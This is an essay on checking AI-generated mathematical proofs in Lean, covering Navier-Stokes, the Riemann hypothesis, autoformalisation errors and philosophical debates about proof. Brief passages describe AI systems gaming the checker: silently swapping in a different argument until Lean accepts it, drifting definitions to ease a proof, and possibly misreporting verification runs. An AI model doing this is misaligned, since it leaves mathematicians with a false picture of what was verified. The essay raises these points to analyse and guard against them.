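Some statements take far longer to read than these. Buzzard describes a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions not yet in Mathlib. No one has proved the conjecture or its negation, so there isn't even a proof to suggest that those definitions are right.

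### What the figures for OpenAI's release count

OpenAI's release of machine-written mathematics in October 2026 shows how easily "comes with Lean code" can mislead. Buzzard's figures count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 722 | Papers in the release |
| About 45% of 722, or roughly 325 | Papers that came with some Lean code, whatever it proves |
| 290 | Theorems that came with Lean code |
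| Around 38 | Theorems among the 290 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem |

The second figure counts papers and the third counts theorems, so neither is a correction of the other. The mismatches are about 13% of the 290 theorems. This does not mean that Lean has confirmed the other 252 main theorems. Buzzard says that for many of the papers nobody had yet worked through the tests he recommends, although he had no reason to expect them to fail.

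Some mathematicians would rather not read formal proofs. Karagila (2026), in *Blog posts from 2026*, says that he hasn't read the Lean proof behind OpenAI's preprint on the Partition Principle, a question in set theory, and doesn't intend to. He could still judge the written paper without reading any code. Some readers thought he should be disregarded as a critic of the preprint because he hadn't read the proof, which would be a reasonable objection if he were disputing that the formal theorem is true.

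Agreement among kernels shows little about whether a proof is described accurately. *The Footprint Moved*, from the small website Artificial Wasteland, reports an audit of the site's own 26 Lean files using Buzzard's questions. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved, and running more kernels would not have revealed this.

### Autoformalisation on a large scale

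People once wrote most formal statements by hand, but AI systems now translate whole books and papers. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes Meta's attempt in spring 2026 to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Meta announced about 45,000 verified declarations in about 500,000 lines of code, and said that 56% of the target statements in one of the books had a formal version.

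Lean users who looked at the results were scathing. Jack McCarthy could not find a single statement without a fatal error in the book he examined. Brian Nugent examined the book on algebraic geometry and found that the system had proved only what was already in Mathlib. These were quick assessments in an online discussion, and each concerned one book. Besides using Lean, Meta had tested whether the translations were faithful, mainly by asking other AI systems, but those tests evidently missed errors that people found quickly.

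Translating a proof raises a different problem from translating a statement. Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two tasks. In the first, the system gets a correct formal statement and a written proof, and has to produce any formal proof that Lean accepts, so success doesn't show whether the written proof is right. In the second, the system has to preserve the meaning of the whole text, including the argument.

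Their simplest example is the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is −1 or more. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted this version would wrongly conclude that the original proof was sound.

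This is predictable, because such systems revise their code until Lean accepts it. If the written argument is wrong, they have to find a different one to succeed.

### Navier-Stokes: one theorem, two proofs

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move. A prize problem, open until 2026, asks whether smooth flows in three dimensions always stay smooth. OpenAI announced a solution on 8 September 2026, and Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) noted the next day that OpenAI had fully formulated its results in Lean.

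OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* states that the code proves that, for every positive viscosity, there are a smooth starting flow and a smooth external force for which no smooth solution lasts forever. One version of the theorem covers all of space and considers only solutions whose kinetic energy stays bounded. The other covers flows that repeat in every direction. Each version corresponds to one of the alternatives in the official prize problem.

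Bastounis and colleagues found two places where the Lean proof departs from OpenAI's written paper. Lemma 8.6 of the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a certain function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean result is weaker because it needs m + 5. The two also differ in how they bound a term involving pressure, with the paper using one measure of the flow and the Lean code using two. The Lean code proves its bound by a substantially different argument, and neither version can easily replace the other.

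The two discrepancies don't show that the written proof is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about its correctness. They also say the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct. The weaker estimate from Lemma 8.6 was evidently strong enough, since the formal proof reaches its conclusion.

The theorem stands, but Lean has not confirmed the written argument. The paper and the code are two justification graphs with the same conclusion, and the kernel has checked only the code. This is enough for a reader who wants to know whether smooth flows can break down. A mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in another paper still has to check the written proof in the ordinary way or prove the four-derivative estimate separately in Lean, because the existing Lean code does not support that estimate.

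### A limit on faithful translation

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their example begins with a textbook that gives a rule for listing polynomials p with whole-number coefficients. For one polynomial on the list, the textbook defines N as the smallest natural number n for which

p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. It then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

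The remark is trivial if N exists. But for some polynomials every n has a solution, so N does not exist and r has no meaning. A faithful translator would then have to refuse. Bastounis and colleagues show that when k is 9 or more, no program can always tell which case it faces. This holds even for a program that could solve the halting problem (telling whether any given program will eventually stop), which no computer can do. They also show that there is no upper limit to how hard similar ambiguities can be.

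A system that always produces a translation can easily mistranslate. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has a solution, since x₁ can be n and x₂ can be 0, so the set of n without a solution is empty. Lean's function for finding the smallest number in a set returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function therefore makes N equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and Lean accepts the remark about r, although the textbook never defined such a number.

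The theorem rules out a translator that is right about every possible text, but it doesn't make a particular translation impossible to check. The same limit applies to people who follow a fixed procedure. A careful textbook would prove that N exists before using it, and the translator could then translate that proof, or report that it was missing, without solving the general problem. The Meta and Navier-Stokes cases are more relevant to most readers than the theorem, because a competent person could find those mistranslations.

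### Definitions that a proof is supposed to vouch for

Axiom's formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups relies on 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard's best evidence that these definitions are correct is that Axiom proved the statement. The file containing the statement uses more than 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, a library of AI-written Lean code.

A reader of this proof has to accept, as one of its leaves, that the words in the 5,600 lines mean what mathematicians mean by them. By the foundationalist standard, the leaves should support the theorem, but Buzzard's coherentist argument uses the proved theorem to support that leaf.

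A successful proof rules out mistakes that would make the statement false, such as leaving a real group off the list, but not mistakes that leave it true but weaker, such as defining "simple" too narrowly or including extra groups on the list. The weaker statement would be like a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that covers only exponents divisible by 4.

How much a successful proof should raise confidence in the definitions depends on which kind of mistake is more common. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is an 80% chance that the definitions are right, a 15% chance of a mistake that makes the statement false, and a 5% chance of one that leaves it true but weaker. If the classification is true, a successful proof rules out only the first kind of mistake, so the chance that the definitions are right rises to 80/85, or 94%. If the 15% and 5% are swapped, it rises only to 80/95, or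 84%.

These calculations assume that the classification is true, which mathematicians already believed because of an earlier, human proof. For a surprising new theorem, a successful formal proof can make it less likely that the definitions are right. If the theorem had only a 10% chance of being true, the definitions would be correct and the statement provable in 8% of all cases (a tenth of 80%), while in another 5% a mistake would have made the statement weaker but provable. A successful proof would then lower the chance that the definitions are right from 80% to 8/13, or 62%. Buzzard's argument is therefore weakest for new results, where people most want a formal proof. Anyone who uses the truth of the classification to support the definitions also can't treat the formal proof as completely independent evidence for the classification.

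It also matters who wrote the definitions and when. An AI system that can change a definition whenever a proof gets stuck may drift towards definitions that make the theorem easier to prove. Settling the definitions before anyone attempts the proof would prevent this.

Another test is to prove further facts from the same definitions and compare them with what mathematicians already know. For example, the smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements, so a definition of that group that gave any other number would be wrong. This is closer to Haack's crossword than to pure coherentism, because the number comes from outside the code. A match isn't conclusive, because simple groups with the same number of elements can still differ, as the two with 20,160 elements do.

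People could also read the definitions. At a minute a line, 5,600 lines would take about 93 hours, which a few specialists could manage. Doing the same for the 250,000 lines around them would be impractical, but a reader who trusts the kernel doesn't need to read those.

### The cost of checking again

Fermat's Last Theorem is the reverse case, with a statement that fits on one line and a formal proof of 13 million lines. A reader can check the statement but probably can't run the proof. Even Buzzard could compile it only on the 96-core machine that Anthropic lent him. Readers without such a machine have to rely on testimony that the code compiles and the kernel accepts the proof, so they need some reason to trust the person who reports it.

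Formal libraries are growing quickly. De Moura puts Mathlib at 2.5 million lines and Tau Ceti at more than 3 million. The code for a single result, the general Courtade–Kumar theorem, exceeds 50 million lines, and some Lean users have proposed libraries of more than a billion. In October 2026 de Moura said that the current way of checking proofs with external kernels did not scale to developments of this size. Lean's developers were working on more compact files and on ways to recheck only what had changed. The following month, people turned to con-leche, one of the verified kernels, to check the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

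The result of checking a proof can also change between versions of the checker. Under a newer release of Lean, two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files no longer compiled, and Lean listed an additional axiom for eight theorems in the others. In the example the site explains, the file and the meaning of its theorem were unchanged, but Lean had found a different proof of a routine fact, and that proof used the extra axiom. To repeat an old check, a reader therefore needs to know which version of Lean it used.

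## Case histories: proofs accepted though no one had read the whole

Mathematicians accepted proofs that nobody had read in full long before they had Lean. The best-known cases are the four-colour theorem in 1976, the Kepler conjecture in 1998 and the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Machines did more of the checking in each case than in the one before.

### The four-colour theorem

Four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat sheet so that no two regions with a common border have the same colour. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of this that a mathematician could read from beginning to end. It stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a mistake in it.

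Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken gave a correct proof in 1976. They supposed that some maps need five colours, took the smallest such map, and showed that it can't exist. The argument has two parts:

1. The smallest such map would have to contain at least one arrangement of regions from a certain list.
2. It can't contain any of them. If it did, one could replace the arrangement with a smaller one, colour the resulting map with four colours, and turn this into a four-colouring of the original map.

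The 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem had two parts. The first showed that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand listed arrangements of regions. People checked this part mostly by hand, over hundreds of pages of diagrams. The second part showed that no such map could contain any of those arrangements. It took more than a thousand hours of computer time, and nobody could read all the calculations, though other programs on other computers repeated them.

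The hand-checked part of Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem contained mistakes. Ulrich Schmidt, a student in Aachen, checked about 40% of that part for a thesis in 1981 and found an error, which Appel and Haken later corrected. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check the whole proof, gave up, and wrote a simpler one that used 633 configurations and also needed a computer. Georges Gonthier completed a formal version of the simpler proof in 2005, using the proof assistant now called Rocq.

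### Whether the computer made mathematics empirical

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting Appel and Haken's proof changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Earlier proofs were surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could go through one and see that the conclusion follows. Nobody had done this for the second part of the new proof. Anyone who accepts it relies on two claims instead:

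- If a certain machine, running a certain program, answers "yes" for every arrangement on the list, then none of them can occur in the smallest counterexample.
- Such a machine did answer "yes" for every arrangement.

The second claim is about what happened when people ran a physical machine, so Tymoczko compared it to the result of an experiment. On this view, people know the four-colour theorem partly from experience, as they know results in physics.

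Tymoczko also imagined a community of Martian mathematicians who revere a genius called Simon. The others can follow Simon's early proofs. His later proofs are too long, and the Martians accept a step because "Simon says" it is right. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form. The difference is that people have good evidence from engineering and physics that computers are reliable.

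Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that ordinary long calculations already depend on experience in this way. In *Content Preservation* (1993) and *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), Tyler Burge instead started with memory. Someone who reaches line 200 of a proof has to remember line 12. If that made "my memory is usually reliable" a premise of the proof, every long proof would be empirical, even those that everyone counts as pure mathematics. Burge held that memory preserves a result without adding to its justification.

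Burge then extended this to other people. A person who understands what someone presents as true is entitled to accept it, unless there is a stronger reason not to. The person needs perception to hear the words, but perception is not part of the grounds for accepting the claim. Burge argued that a computer's output can play the same role, so a mathematician could know a theorem from a printout without the knowledge becoming empirical.

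Burge's account explains well why relying on memory doesn't make a proof part of psychology. It is less helpful for deciding which machines to trust, because his entitlement lasts only while there is no good reason for doubt. Readers of machine-written reports already have such a reason, and so did mathematicians in 1976, when few of them had worked with computer proofs. Given such doubt, Burge and Tymoczko would both look for evidence that the machine is reliable, though they disagree about how to classify the resulting knowledge.

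### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no packing of equal spheres fills a larger share of space than the pyramid in which greengrocers stack oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that divided the problem into many cases. For each case, a computer calculated bounds on quantities constrained by linear inequalities.

The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned 12 referees to Hales's paper. Riehl's *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?* says that after four years they reported being 99% certain the proof was correct, but could not check all the computer calculations. The editor, Robert MacPherson, told Hales that the referees had run out of energy and would never be able to certify the proof. The journal published it in 2005. The unabridged version had 339 pages and about 3 gigabytes of computer files.

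A reader of the journal in 2005 relied on the referees, and the referees relied on Hales and his programs for the calculations they couldn't check. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that much knowledge depends on other people in this way. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. Suppose B has good reasons to believe something, and A has good reasons to think B has them. Hardwig held that A then has good reason to believe it too, even if A has never seen B's evidence and couldn't follow it. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), he added that A depends on B's honesty as well as skill.

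The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a "trust bottleneck", in which no mathematician can personally verify every result they need, so they rely on people they know and journals they respect. Hardwig's principle still requires someone to have the evidence. The referees had good reason to think that Hales was careful, but only Hales and his collaborator Samuel Ferguson had been through all the calculations.

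Hales wanted more certainty than the 99% reported by the referees of his proof of the Kepler conjecture. In 2003 he started a project to produce a formal proof. In 2009 the team published a list of errors in the original proof, none of which overturned the theorem. Hales and his colleagues finished the formal proof in August 2014. He estimates that it took about 20 work-years and runs to about 500,000 lines.

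No one read the formal proof from end to end either. Verifying some of its inequalities took about 5,000 hours of processor time. The team proved one part in Isabelle and the rest in HOL Light, so people had to confirm that the statement proved in Isabelle matched the one assumed in HOL Light. Even so, a reader now had to trust two small kernels and that comparison, rather than a large collection of custom-written programs. The formal proof ended serious dispute about whether the theorem was true.

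### The Riemann hypothesis in a day

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Lean's library Mathlib has a definition of the hypothesis that amounts to one line:

if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is ½

The exception for 1 is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

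On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude, which also covers the generalised hypothesis for a family of similar functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a full-time reader about 140 years at a minute a line. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released only the code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

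Andrew Sutherland of MIT began checking it that day and posted the results as they came in. The table gives the main results from Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

| Time on 20 November (UTC) | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16:43 | Compile all 175,187 modules (files of code) | No errors |
| About 18:17 | Replay every module through Lean's kernel | All accepted |
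| 19:05 | Run the separate kernel nanoda on an exported copy of the proof | Accepted after 28 minutes |
| 21:19 | Run con-leche, a verified kernel, on the same copy | Accepted after 3 minutes |
| 21:19 | Compare the five main theorems with separately written statements | All five matched |
| About 21:55 | Run Lean4Lean on every module | All accepted, five of them on a second attempt |
| 22:05 | Run Comparator, and Lean's own kernel on the exported copy | Still running |

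The five theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof's copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one, which rules out an altered definition of the zeta function.

Five modules first failed in Lean4Lean because they exceeded its limit on the number of steps, and they passed when Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and its Rust counterpart con-ron that came with the latest Lean neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they couldn't handle one of its definitions. A newer version of con-leche could. If con-leche's own consistency proof covers that version, it answers the worry that someone loosened the checker to let the proof through.

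The next afternoon, the Lean and Mathlib communities announced that they had full confidence in the proof. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file, Comparator had finished, and con-ron had also accepted the proof. The communities certified the Riemann hypothesis but not the generalised version, although Sutherland's checks covered both. Mathlib already contained the definition of the Riemann hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.

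Claude helped find the proof, and it wrote con-leche and con-leche's consistency proof. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as did Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who reported the same verdict on 21 November. Claude's part in the checking therefore looks like the self-checks that philosophers worry about. But the checkers produced the verdicts, and the official kernel and nanoda have other developers. If Claude Code had misreported a run, anyone who repeated it without Claude would have got a different result.

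### A proof that people could read

About an hour and a half after Sutherland's computer finished compiling the code, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) stressed that the proof was all human work. The number theorist Brian Conrad had been studying it for months and had given extensive feedback. Vakil had hoped to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the draft, but now wanted people to check it quickly.

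Masullo had worked on the problem for 12 years, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Its article *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026) outlined the strategy within a day. A classical formula balances a sum over primes against a sum over zeros. Masullo measured functions unusually coarsely, so that only zeros in a narrow band around the critical line (real part ½) would show up in the calculation, and then made the band as narrow as he liked.

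About eight hours after the draft appeared, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of different AI models. These reports alone don't refute the proof, because Masullo might be able to repair the problems and AI checkers sometimes raise false alarms. Still, mathematicians had an agreed reason to accept the Lean code but not the draft.

Vakil had relied on the kind of evidence Hardwig describes. He wrote that he had "great faith in Brian's judgement", and he had good grounds for it. Conrad's months of reading were evidence in the draft's favour, but weaker evidence than a check of every step. The readable proof also had the advantage that people could find specific faults in it within hours, because they and their models could follow its reasoning.

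### What De Toffoli and Duede want from a proof

In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think that mathematicians need more than a formal certificate. They distinguish a proof in the logical sense, which is a valid deduction that a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, which contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, explain to one another and use elsewhere. A logical proof used to be intelligible too, because nobody could write a very complicated deduction without first having some of the ideas. AI systems can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one.

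They wrote this about OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes equations, which they called an answer rather than a solution. They accept that a Lean proof provides certainty and that intelligibility isn't enough by itself. One of their examples is William Thurston's geometrization theorem for a class of three-dimensional spaces. Thurston offered a major insight with incomplete proofs, which two critics said could have blocked progress in the field.

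After the Riemann announcement, De Toffoli and Duede argued in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proofs have needed to be intelligible and shareable to justify mathematical beliefs. Their reason is that a proof gives grounds that don't depend on testimony, since anyone with the right training can, in principle, check it without trusting anyone else.

This reason doesn't support the whole claim, because someone may be able to check the Riemann proof alone without understanding it.

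### Whether a rerun would convince someone who trusts no one

In *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009), Kenny Easwaran calls a proof transferable if a relevant expert would become convinced just by considering its steps, without taking anyone's word for anything.

Easwaran used this to solve the philosopher Don Fallis's puzzle about prime numbers. A standard way to test whether a number is prime is to pick other numbers at random and do a quick calculation with each. A prime always passes, while a number that isn't prime passes for at most a quarter of the possible choices, so its chance of passing 20 times in a row is less than one in a trillion. Mathematicians don't accept 20 passes as a proof, yet they accept a long written proof, which is far more likely to contain a mistake.

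Easwaran's explanation is that a reader of the 20 calculations has to trust that their author chose the numbers at random. For example, 2,047 isn't prime, since it is 23 × 89, but it passes the test when the chosen number is 2. A dishonest author could publish that calculation alone, and every line would be correct.

The verdict of Hales's referees and the joint statement on the Riemann hypothesis are both testimony, which other people have to take on trust. But an expert can also download the exported Riemann proof and run con-leche on it, without relying on anyone's report of an earlier check. This takes about 50 gigabytes of memory and less than four minutes on a 64-thread machine. The check doesn't depend on how Alpöge and Claude found the proof, whereas the prime test depends on how its author chose the numbers.

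The expert still has to trust con-leche and the computer. Someone who distrusts con-leche can use a checker by another author or write one, as many people have done. Trust in the computer is harder to remove, and relying on it still makes the check an experiment in Tymoczko's sense, although the expert now performs it personally.

On a strict reading, the rerun fails Easwaran's test, because the expert hasn't considered the steps the computer checked. How much this matters depends partly on whether Burge is right to compare running a reliable program to relying on memory. An expert who reads a 300-page proof can't hold it all in mind at once and has to rely on memory for most of it. If the comparison holds, a rerun comes close to considering the steps, but if Tymoczko is right, it is evidence of another kind. Either way, the rerun serves the main purpose of transferability, since the expert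 no longer depends on other people's word that the proof is sound.

Most mathematicians won't run the check themselves and will believe the theorem because others say they have checked it, just as readers of the *Annals* believed the referees. They are still better off than Hales's readers were in 2005. Anyone who doubts the reports can repeat the check in an afternoon on a rented computer, so a false report would probably not last long. The referees had spent four years on Hales's proof, and few people would have tried to repeat their work.

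### Knowing that and understanding why

Kevin Buzzard says that to understand something is to "make it fit in your brain", so that you could work out the result again from the idea. His example, in Fortune (2026), is the claim that 131 × 137 is four million. A calculator shows that this particular claim is false. Buzzard can also see why, because the product of two odd numbers is never even, and the same reason rules out an even answer for any other pair of odd numbers.

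Philosophers haven't agreed on a definition of mathematical understanding. According to Boston Review, recent proposals include being able to reconstruct the plan behind a proof and having the abilities needed to reason successfully. By any of these standards, a person can check a proof without understanding it. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes checking all the Lean proofs in OpenAI's October release without understanding any of them. McBurnett also quotes Buzzard's comment on the Riemann proof that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

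In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), Thurston wrote that the controversy over the four-colour theorem had little to do with doubts about the proof. He thought mathematicians wanted to understand why the theorem was true, which a list of cases didn't explain. He probably understated the early doubts, since people such as Schmidt looked for errors and found some. His account fits the reaction to the Riemann proof much better.

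In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Terence Tao (2026) treats understanding as a matter of degree, ranking three heavily AI-assisted results by how "digested" they are. The first, on the Euler equations of fluid flow, has a human-readable proof as well as a Lean version. The paper for the second, on the Navier-Stokes equations, has a clear general strategy but still needs to be written properly. The Riemann proof comes last because it exists only in Lean. Tao expects digesting it to take some time, though having a human author to ask helps.

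Digestion matters for practical reasons too. In September, Tao (2026) warned on Mathstodon that a solution produced mainly by AI could spoil a problem as a source of further advances. The Navier-Stokes problem, for example, has little direct use in weather forecasting, where simulations already work well. Much of its value was in the methods people expected to develop by solving it. Avigad (2026) similarly argues in *The Future of Mathematics* that solving problems no longer goes together with improving mathematical understanding when AI does the work.

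Current incentives don't encourage mathematicians to explain their proofs. Computational Complexity observed in September that mathematicians had begun using Lean to time-stamp their claim to a theorem before writing an explanation. In his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, which McBurnett quotes, Tao called for less emphasis on being first and more on explaining, refereeing and improving proofs until each result has "its right proof rather than its first proof".

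The Lean and Mathlib communities took a narrower view of their task. They certified that the proof was correct and said they looked forward to others explaining its ideas. This division of labour seems sensible, as long as nobody mistakes the certificate for an explanation. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* argues that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have epistemic value. That is plausible if the value is insight, since a flawed proof can contain a good idea and a correct one can teach readers very little. It is much less plausible if the value is a justified belief that the theorem is true, which the Riemann proof provided on the first day.

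A council can close a bridge once it knows that a girder is failing, but the engineer who repairs it needs to know why the girder is failing.

Some understanding of the Riemann proof came quickly. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into 14 components and summarises the route. An arithmetical part shows that certain sums over primes stay below a limit in some very distant ranges. An analytical part shows that a zero with real part greater than ½ would break that limit. Zeros off the line with real part ½ would come in mirrored pairs because of the zeta function's symmetry, so this also rules out zeros on the other side. Most of the difficulty lies in proving the limit.

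On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a rewritten Lean proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. It passed six kernels (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). At a minute a line, one person could now read the whole proof in about eight months of full-time work, though reading the code might not reveal the ideas behind it.

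Four days later, *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026) extended the method to another family of functions. This suggests that a result can lead to new ones before mathematicians have an intelligible proof of it. But the paper's only listed author is a company, so it is hard to tell how well any person understands the method. The new proof also assumes three results from the literature. Lean has checked that the main theorems follow from those results, but readers have to trust other mathematicians that the results themselves are correct.

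People were also starting to explain the original proof to one another. The number theorist Jack Thorne gave a talk on it in Cambridge to a packed lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Rubinstein had already written a 265-page draft guide with the help of three AI systems. It aims to explain the proof in the style of classical number theory, but its central inequality rests on thirteen hypotheses that the guide doesn't prove. Someone who only wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true can ignore these hypotheses, because the Lean proof doesn't depend on the guide.
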